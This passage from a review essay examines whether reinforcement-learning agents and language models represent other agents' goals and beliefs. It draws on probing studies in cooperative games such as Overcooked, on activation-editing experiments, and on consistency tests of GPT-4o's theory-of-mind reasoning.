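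The network may also not use the information a probe finds. As Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) point out in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, a probe shows only that information can be decoded. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from language models that play a board game. One direction in the activations separates positions where X moves next from those where O does, but pushing the activations along it does not by itself determine the model's move.

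### Three players and three landmarks

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of this kind. Three players move on a plane with three landmarks. They share a reward that is highest when a different player stands at each landmark and nobody collides. Each player sees its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other players. It has no memory and does not see the others' velocities, so it must judge where they are going from a single snapshot.

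After training the network, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and fitted a separate probe for each step to predict the landmark where another player would end up. Probes on the first hidden layer were 55% to 80% accurate, compared with 33% by chance, and their accuracy generally rose during the episode. Probes on the raw input and on the chosen actions did little better than chance, and the second hidden layer was less informative than the first. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the network transforms its input in a way that makes the others' intentions explicit.

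But much of the probes' accuracy could come from the distances between players and landmarks. The probes beat chance even at the first step, and the researchers suggest that this may reflect an assumption that each player goes to its closest landmark. A linear probe cannot compute distances from raw coordinates, but a layer of nonlinear units can make distances easier for the probe to read, possibly even if the layer's weights are random. An untrained network would therefore have been a better comparison than the raw input.

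Chance is also too low a baseline. The hidden layer contains information about the player's own destination, which the probes predict more accurately than anyone else's. If the three players always ended up at different landmarks, a probe that used only this information could rule out one landmark and guess another player's destination correctly half the time. The reported accuracy is higher than that, so elimination cannot fully explain it, but the margin is small early in the episode.

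One reviewer objected to calling a landmark an intention. Matiisen and colleagues replied that they meant a concrete plan to cover that landmark, not the desire behind it. Such a plan is close to what the working definition calls a goal. But where a partner ends up depends partly on what the other players do, including the probed player, so the label reflects the outcome of their interaction as well as what the partner intended.

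### Partners with a fixed spot

To test the players with new partners, Matiisen and colleagues put each one with two simple programs, called "Sheldon" agents, that each go straight to their own landmark every time. The player only has to go to the remaining landmark. The table shows how often all three landmarks were covered under each of four training methods.

| Training | With the partners from training | With fixed partners |
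|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Several versions of each player | 60.8% | 29.5% |
| One network for all three players | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Order of the players shuffled in every episode | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The ordinary players did much worse with fixed partners because they had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run that Matiisen and colleagues report in the 2018 version of the study, the third player was at landmark 3 in 99% of the cases where all three landmarks were covered. When fixed partners left only landmark 3 free, it succeeded in 78% of episodes. It succeeded in 5% when only landmark 1 was free and 2% when only landmark 2 was free. In training, it had almost never met a partner that took landmark 3.

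Shuffling the order in which each player's input lists the others largely removed the problem. That order is normally fixed, so a player can learn that the one listed first goes to landmark 1. This habit no longer works when the order changes from episode to episode.

The probe results above come from the shuffled players, which did almost as well with fixed partners as with familiar ones, so they don't show that a network can represent its partners' intentions and still fail with new partners. The researchers had switched to the shuffled players because the ordinary players were too predictable. In the training run above, a probe that always named each player's favourite landmark would have been right in about 83% of the cases where all three landmarks were covered.

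The ordinary players are still some evidence that a network can represent others' intentions and fail with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues report that these players' first hidden layer, too, was more informative about the others than their input was. The players probably contained some information about where their partners were going, but that information is of little use to a player that heads for landmark 3 almost regardless of what its partners do.

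### Cooks of different speeds

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave their players a strong incentive to distinguish between partners. The players were trained on Overcooked, a two-player soup-making game similar to the one Sequeira and colleagues used. Each player is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory, here 128 numbers, from one step to the next. Unlike ToMnet, which has a character embedding, the network has no part reserved for information about others, and its reward depends only on the cooking.

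Partners differ in how long they must wait between actions, with one delay for preparing ingredients and another for serving. The player can use an extra action to tell the partner which job to do. To make the most soup, the player has to find out what each partner is good at. During training, the researchers drew both delays independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps. In the test, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

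Delays of 2 and 3 are therefore familiar, 8 lies between two training values, and 0 and 10 lie outside the trained range. Of the 25 possible test pairs, four combine two familiar delays, five include an 8 but no 0 or 10, and 16 include a 0 or a 10. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe their 24 test partners as new, but only 21 of the pairs include an unfamiliar delay. The two delays outside the range also differ in how far they depart from training. If a delay counts the idle steps between actions, a partner with a delay of 10 acts only about 9% less often than the slowest training partner, while one with a delay of 0 acts twice as often as the fastest. The published averages mix all these cases, so good results could come mostly from interpolation.

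The player trained with many partners made more soup across the five kitchens than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also more often gave partners the job they were faster at. But when the researchers let the player itself act faster, it settled on a strategy that ignored the partner's abilities.

To see what the memory contained, the researchers fitted linear probes to the average memory state up to a given step. At the start of an episode, the probes could not predict the partner's speed. Their accuracy rose as the player gained experience with the partner, and it was highest for the player trained with many partners. It was lowest for a player that trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs, below even the player trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge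 when a player can use them to influence its partner.

The ranking may have another cause. A player that assigns jobs has to keep track of its assignments, which depend on the partner's speeds. A probe could read the speeds partly from that record, which a player without the extra action does not have. The probes' training and test episodes also involved the same partners, with different starting states. A stricter test would fit the probe on some partners and apply it to others.

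The single-partner player had no reason to learn to measure a partner's speed, because its partner's speed never varied in training. Yet the probes could partly read new partners' speeds from its memory, presumably because a fast partner changes the kitchen faster and the memory retains traces of those changes. The player had never learned to use this information, and it adapted less well to new partners than the player trained with many partners.

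In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the player moved the new partner to the other job. Its memory states shifted to resemble those from episodes with partners like the new one. Half of the player's training episodes had included such a swap, so it had been trained to handle one. The memory may have caused the reassignment, but the swap also changed what the player saw, so the experiment does not isolate the memory's effect.

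Even players that could see only their own square of the kitchen adapted somewhat to new partners. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying amounts of random error. With six new partners, a player trained with many partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These players could learn about a partner only from its effects, such as whether ingredients arrived. A rule like "prepare the ingredients yourself if none arrive" could produce much of this adaptation.

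The player doesn't have to represent a partner's goal or belief in any of these experiments. It learns the partner's ability, and the researchers impose the delays on networks that already know how to cook. In the main experiments, the player sets the partner's goal by assigning it a job. The partner sees the whole kitchen, so it has no false beliefs for the player to track. The player can estimate a delay from little more than a count of the partner's actions and the time they took, much as an observer can predict the random agents in the mazes from counts alone.

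### New partners in new kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a player in randomly generated kitchens with partners at early, middle and late stages of their own training. They also trained it to predict the next state of the kitchen, which is hard to do well without anticipating the partner's moves, though it is not quite a prediction about the partner. The player did better than the competing methods in unfamiliar kitchens and with unfamiliar partners, including 73 people.

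Zhang and colleagues could use a linear probe to identify a partner's training stage from the player's memory, and the probe's accuracy rose over the episode. The probe failed on a comparison player that had only played with copies of itself. In games with people, those the probe classed as late-stage also reported the most experience with Overcooked. In one situation, the player put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but finished a soup by itself at another pot if the partner was less skilled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do.

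Success with strangers may require much less than representing their intentions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten players, each only with itself, then paired them with one another. In two of the five standard kitchens, the players scored almost exactly as well with strangers as with themselves (257 against 259 in one, and 278 against 278 in the other). These kitchens probably allow few good strategies, so a stranger rarely does anything surprising.

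In the other three kitchens, scores with strangers were far lower. Gessler and colleagues then started the players' training episodes from situations that arise when two different players meet, though the players still trained only with themselves. This raised the average score with strangers from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. The players had mostly been failing because they couldn't handle unfamiliar situations in the kitchen, such as an onion on an unusual counter, rather than because they failed to generalise about other minds.

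Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens in which only one player can see the recipe. Training on the wider range of starting situations was not enough for players to work well with strangers there. In the simplest version, players trained this way scored 156 with themselves and −17 with strangers, because each had invented its own signals for the recipe. Success with strangers in such a kitchen would be stronger evidence that a player interprets its partner.

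### Representation against success

The table sorts these players by whether researchers found information about partners inside them and by how well they adapted to new ones.

| | Adapts to new partners | Adapts poorly or less well |
|---|---|---|
| **Information about partners is readable** | Mon-Williams and colleagues: player trained with many partners (speed). Zhang and colleagues: main player (skill). Matiisen and colleagues: shuffled players (destination). | Mon-Williams and colleagues: player trained with one partner (speed). Probably Matiisen and colleagues: ordinary players (destination). |
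| **It is not readable, or the network cannot store it** | No confirmed case. Candidate: Gessler and colleagues, players trained with themselves, in two kitchens. | Zhang and colleagues: comparison player (skill). Mon-Williams and colleagues: player without memory (speed). |

A network can contain readable information about its partners and still adapt poorly to new ones, although the best example concerns speed rather than intentions. The placements are also rough. Even with familiar partners, the shuffled players covered all the landmarks in only about two-fifths of episodes, so their success with new partners is modest.

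Nobody probed the players that Gessler and colleagues trained, so the lower left cell is still empty. There is some reason to think it could be filled. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) found that language-model agents working together in simulated environments gained mainly from information about what their partner was currently doing, and that explicitly predicting the partner's next action did not reliably improve on this.

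A linear probe that finds nothing would not fill the cell, because the network might store the information in a form the probe cannot read. Researchers would have to remove whatever information about the partner they can find and show that the player still does well with new partners. The same experiment would help with the upper left cell, because if removing the information makes the player treat all new partners alike, the player was using it to adapt.

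### Changing the variable during play

Lorè and colleagues show how such a removal can work. They studied language models playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or exploit the other, with an exchange of messages before each round. They found a direction *d* in the activations, of length 1, that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. They then removed it every time a model chose an action:

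*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

The rest of the game continued from the altered choices, so each one changed what both players responded to afterwards. Without the direction, the two models tested switched between cooperating and exploiting more often, so their play depended on it. But the direction represents what a message is about, which is not the same as what the partner intends.

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small grid world in which two players must reach separate goals through three corridors, without colliding and without being told each other's goal. A probe on one player's memory could not identify the other's corridor at the start, but by the fifth step it could, with an F1 score of 0.90. The researcher then added the probe's direction for a different corridor to the memory during a live game. This slightly shifted the probabilities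 of the player's next action, but the player hardly changed course. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random direction.

This null result could mean that the player did not use the information or, as the post suggests, that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor is not the one the rest of the network uses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same technique successfully in a one-player puzzle game, where adding a probe's directions made the network carry out different plans of its own.

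The edit may also have been too local. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers moved an agent's goal or position in a grid and copied the resulting activations into a run with the original layout. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's action in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers always did. An edit in one place can therefore fail to change behaviour even when the network uses the information.

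The corridor players were not strangers either, since they had trained together and shared the same weights. One player's memory might therefore reveal the other's goal only because both networks compute the same things. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tested simulated football players with edited activations against different opponents, but the edits changed the players' own behaviour rather than a representation of the opponent.

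No published study appears to have both edited a player's representation of its partner and tested the player with new partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen game would suit such a test. A researcher could pair the player with an unfamiliar partner that is fast at preparing ingredients, edit the player's memory to indicate a partner that is fast at serving, and see whether the player reassigns the partner to serving. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect. To test for goals and beliefs, the game would need partners that differ in both and can be wrong about the kitchen. The researcher would then need to edit each separately, as Doering and colleagues did in a network that only predicts.

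## Do language models predict unfamiliar agents through one consistent model of minds?

Rabinowitz and colleagues could list the 120 agents in ToMnet's training population and say exactly how each test agent differed from them. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which learns from a large share of what people have written. That text contains many characters who pursue goals and act on mistaken beliefs. A character in a new story may have a new name, but a character in the training text has probably had the same combination of goal and belief.

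Researchers have therefore tried to make the test new. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kosinski had an assistant write forty false-belief stories by hand, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But a new story can follow an old pattern, so Ullman changed familiar stories in ways that changed the answer. In one familiar story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but in many such cases GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) share the worry about memorised tests and test 17 models on a balanced set of 192 variants.

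Another approach is to test whether a model's answers to logically related questions are consistent. If the model has one procedure for combining beliefs and desires, its answers should be consistent however familiar each question is, so the test doesn't require knowing what the model was trained on.

### Fruit and films

From their view of theory of mind as a causal model, Muchovej and colleagues derive three requirements:

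- Coherence: the observer combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically when it predicts actions.
- Abstraction: it applies the same principles to situations that look different on the surface.
- Consistency: the mental states it infers from an action are ones from which it would predict that action.

They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the task with the box and the distant basket. They combined the 27 pairings of belief and desire with nine possible actual contents to make 243 prompts. The character cannot see the contents, so the contents should not affect the prediction.

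Muchovej and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their study that GPT-4o agreed with a rule-based rational model in 87% of the prompts, hardly better than the 85% it would have scored by always answering "the box". But GPT-4o gave that answer in only 74% of prompts. These percentages imply that it chose the basket in 34 of the 36 prompts where crossing the room makes sense and in 29 prompts where it does not, so it was clearly using beliefs and desires.

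The second task has the same logical structure. A character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, but not both. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about the films and likes one or both genres. The earlier film corresponds to the box. On this task, GPT-4o agreed with the rational model in 60% of prompts, below the 85% it would have scored by always choosing the earlier film.

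All of GPT-4o's errors were choices of the later film. It chose that film in all 36 prompts where doing so is rational, and in 97 others. The published figures suggest that in 86 of those 97, the character liked something in both films or in neither, so the shorter wait was the only reason to choose the earlier one. Muchovej and colleagues likewise suspect that performance dropped because the character had to weigh time instead of effort. That makes the failure weaker evidence against one consistent model of minds, because an observer could use the same model for both tasks and assume that festival-goers don't much mind waiting. The tasks are also not quite equivalent. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes only romance has to sit through the action in a mixed film.

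The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer mental states from actions, and compared its answers across the two tasks.

| GPT-4o's task | Prompts per task | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action from belief and desire | 243 | 0.48 |
| Infer the belief from action and desire | 54 | 0.78 |
| Infer the desire from action and belief | 162 | 0.18 |
| Infer both from the action | 18 | 0.39 |

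Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 and conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds. Differences in how much effort each action is assumed to take could also lower these correlations. If waiting takes little effort, choosing to wait is weaker evidence of what somebody dislikes than choosing to walk across the room.

### From actions back to minds

The consistency test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o with itself on a single task. The test applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions, as in inverse planning, to calculate which mental states GPT-4o should infer from each action. GPT-4o's actual inferences did not correlate closely with the calculated ones.

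Muchovej and colleagues then used a more lenient test, checking whether GPT-4o would predict the same action from the mental state it had inferred from that action. It did so in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the task and the kind of inference. They conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated.

That conclusion is too strong. The two possible actions appear equally often in the prompts, so an observer that named mental states at random would succeed half the time. Most of GPT-4o's scores are well above that. Some prompts also have no good answer. For example, a character who likes both fruits has no reason to cross the room, so no belief can explain why it did. According to the rational model, a sixth of the questions about beliefs and over a quarter of those about desires have this kind of problem.

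When GPT-4o had to infer the belief and the desire together, there was always a pair that explained the action. GPT-4o found such a pair in 16 of 18 prompts on one task but only 10 of 18 on the other, which is about what guessing would achieve. This is the clearest sign in the study that GPT-4o did not use one model in both directions, although 18 prompts per task is a very small sample.

### Newer models

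Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to perform similarly but acknowledged that later ones might develop a theory of mind. Nobody seems to have published results from the fruit and film tests for newer models, so the evidence about those models comes from other tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the tests change slightly.

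Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the questions in five benchmarks directly. It averaged 73%, with scores ranging from 49% to 87% across the benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 96% with their own method, which makes a model write out what each character saw, believed, wanted and did before it answers. But the method itself supplies much of the model of minds, including the rules that beliefs change only through what a character sees or hears and that actions follow from beliefs and goals. The high score shows that a language model can apply such rules when given them, but not that it uses them unprompted.

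*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models act on what they can report about others. The models controlled agents in a simulated household, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. On the harder tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts. Yet Google's Gemini Pro correctly answered questions about its partners' knowledge in all three attempts on 37.5% of those tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can say what their partners know but cannot reliably use that information.

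The gap arises partly because the harder set was generated mostly from examples of tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks on average but answered the questions correctly in only 28%, so it often succeeded without being able to report what its partners knew. In both sets, the models' reports did not match their actions, which is hard to explain if both depend on one accurate model of the partner.

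### Rewarding the right answers

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) makes novelty easier to define because researchers know what is in that set. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions about mental states. They first checked eight datasets for shortcuts by having a language model propose simple rules and measuring whether superficial features, such as an answer's length, revealed which answer was correct.

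Four of the eight tests had serious shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, which has nested questions like those of Wang and Wang, a system can ignore every character except the first one named and answer with where the object was when that character left. This rule gives the right answer 95% of the time, and 99% of the time on the most deeply nested questions. Shortcuts were more common in questions about where someone thinks an object is than in questions about intentions.

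Fine-tuning the larger model on ExploreToM, one of the four flawed datasets, raised its accuracy on new ExploreToM stories from 62% to about 95% but lowered its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44% to about 35%. Testing only on ExploreToM would have missed this decline.

Zhong and colleagues then used the four datasets that had passed their check to compare two ways of training a model. The first trains the model to reproduce correct answers. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on material unlike its fine-tuning data.

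| Test | Before fine-tuning | Reproducing answers | Rewarded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order questions after first-order training, OpenToM | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Second-order questions after first-order training, ToMATO | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Five new settings, such as a medieval castle | 47.8% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Training on OpenToM, test on ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
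| Training on OpenToM, test on ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Rewarded reasoning improved every kind of transfer, but by very different amounts. Accuracy was only about two points lower in new settings than in the original apartment, though the questions came from the same benchmark. Accuracy on second-order questions also rose a lot, but it remained about 20 points below accuracy on first-order questions in OpenToM. Transfer to another dataset was the weakest. Accuracy on ToMATO rose by only three points, whereas training on ToMATO itself raised it to 90%. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, but a model can do well there by using shortcuts.

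The researchers also made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, these edits lowered accuracy from 89% to 81% for the model trained with rewarded reasoning, and from 83% to 66% for the model trained on answers alone. The first model evidently relied more on what the characters wanted. But its reward scored each answer separately, so its training did not require the mental states it inferred to match the actions it would predict.

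### Goals and beliefs that nobody listed in advance

A hand-built observer can infer only the goals and beliefs that its designers listed. AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids such a list by having a language model propose the possibilities. It did badly against ROTE in Jha and colleagues' tests. Suppose a man looks into his fridge, closes it and walks to a shop, and AutoToM is asked what he wants.

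1. The language model extracts the observable facts and decides which mental variables might matter, such as his goal and his belief about what is in the fridge.
2. It proposes a few values for each variable. He might want milk or some fresh air, and he might believe that the milk has run out or that there is plenty.
3. It estimates the probability of each step, for example that he would go to the shop if he wanted milk and believed that he had none. AutoToM discards unlikely possibilities and combines the rest by Bayes' rule.
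4. If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental variable or considers earlier events.

To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, AutoToM calculates the utility of a model M for a question q, given the observed facts X:

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α · |M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when several answers are about equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each. If a model with only a goal variable gives milk and fresh air equal probability, the entropy is 0.69. If adding the belief about the fridge raises the probability of milk to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33. With α = 0.1, the utility rises from −0.79 to −0.53, so AutoToM keeps the belief variable. The utility depends on how confident the answer is, whether or not it is correct, so AutoToM can also keep a variable that makes a wrong answer more certain.

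AutoToM is consistent in a way that GPT-4o was not, because it calculates mental states from its own estimates of how people act. Whenever it includes both a goal and a belief, it also has the separate variables that the working definition requires, although these are in the program around the language model rather than in the network. It is less certain that AutoToM is abstract, because its inferences will change if the language model's estimates change when a scenario involves films instead of fruit. AutoToM also cannot infer a goal that the language model never generates.

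Its results depend heavily on the language model. Zhong and colleagues found that it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on OpenToM only from 46% to 57%. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 82% across the five benchmarks, nine percentage points more than GPT-5.4 scored when asked directly.

### How a language model looks up a belief

Correct answers about beliefs could also come from a variable inside the network. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for such a variable in three models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds.

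As the network reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network finds the drink stored with the same marks and retrieves that drink's own mark, "first drink". It then uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

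Researchers tested this account by copying activations between stories. The answer to the original story was coffee, its second drink, and the answer to the other story was tea, its first drink. When they copied the middle-layer activations at the last word from the other story into the original, the answer changed from coffee to beer, the original story's first drink. The copied activations must have represented "the first drink" rather than "tea". Copying activations from later layers changed the answer to tea.

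If a story states that Carla can observe Bob, another lookback retrieves information about him when the question is about her beliefs. This lookback is more relevant to theory of mind, because when neither character sees the other, the model only has to retrieve who poured what and answer "unknown" about anything a character did not do.

The mechanism only partly carried over to new stories. In stories from the BigToM benchmark, Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same kinds of lookback, but the network stored the information in different parts of its activations. In stories with three characters who could not observe one another, the one model they examined used the same mechanism. When characters could observe one another, none of the three models answered reliably, so the researchers had no working mechanism to trace.

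Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, examined how a network keeps a belief separate from the facts. If Anna believes a red cup is blue, models with 7 billion parameters answer "blue" when asked about her belief and "red" when asked about the cup. They found that a small part of the activations, the slot, holds the colour. Editing the slot changed answers about the real colour as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, active when the question is asked, determines whether the network answers with the belief or with reality.

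The slot worked both for beliefs stated in the text and for those the model had to infer from what Anna saw. The main results held in three families of models. Whiten described this sort of variable, in which several cues lead to one internal quantity. But the stories came from a few templates, nearly all the answers were colours, and the models were never asked what Anna would do.

The mechanism may not be specific to minds, either. A student thesis by Sahin (2026), *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reports that the same network components matter for a person's outdated belief and for an outdated photograph. Heyes had asked for similar controls in animal tests. A general mechanism for outdated representations could still track beliefs accurately. But to predict actions, a network would have to combine the mechanism's output with a goal, and these studies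 do not test that step.

### People are inconsistent too

One reply is that people would also fail a demand for perfect consistency. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people contradict themselves when they turn vague beliefs into numbers or actions, and that their answers depend on how the question is asked. People also struggle with deeply nested beliefs, and GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order questions in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2025).

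Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rule-based models, so their results don't show how consistent people would be on the same prompts. This is a good objection to using a correlation of 1 as the standard. If people also treated waiting for a film differently from walking to a basket, GPT-4o's failure on the second task would be much weaker evidence that it lacks a consistent model of minds.

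But human inconsistency is not evidence that a language model has a single model of minds. If people also inferred mental states that did not explain the action in eight of 18 cases, we would have reason to doubt that they used a single model for that task. The pattern of errors also matters, because an observer with one model and occasional lapses should make scattered mistakes, while an observer that relies on familiar story patterns should fail systematically when a detail such as a transparent bag changes the answer.

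*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single hidden quantity for each case can account for a model's responses to 16 different prompts. For the most capable models, this quantity scored above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered the models' own beliefs, not beliefs they attributed to others. Applying the same analysis to the actions and mental states that newer models attribute to another agent could show whether their answers vary around one estimate of its mind or come from several unrelated ones.
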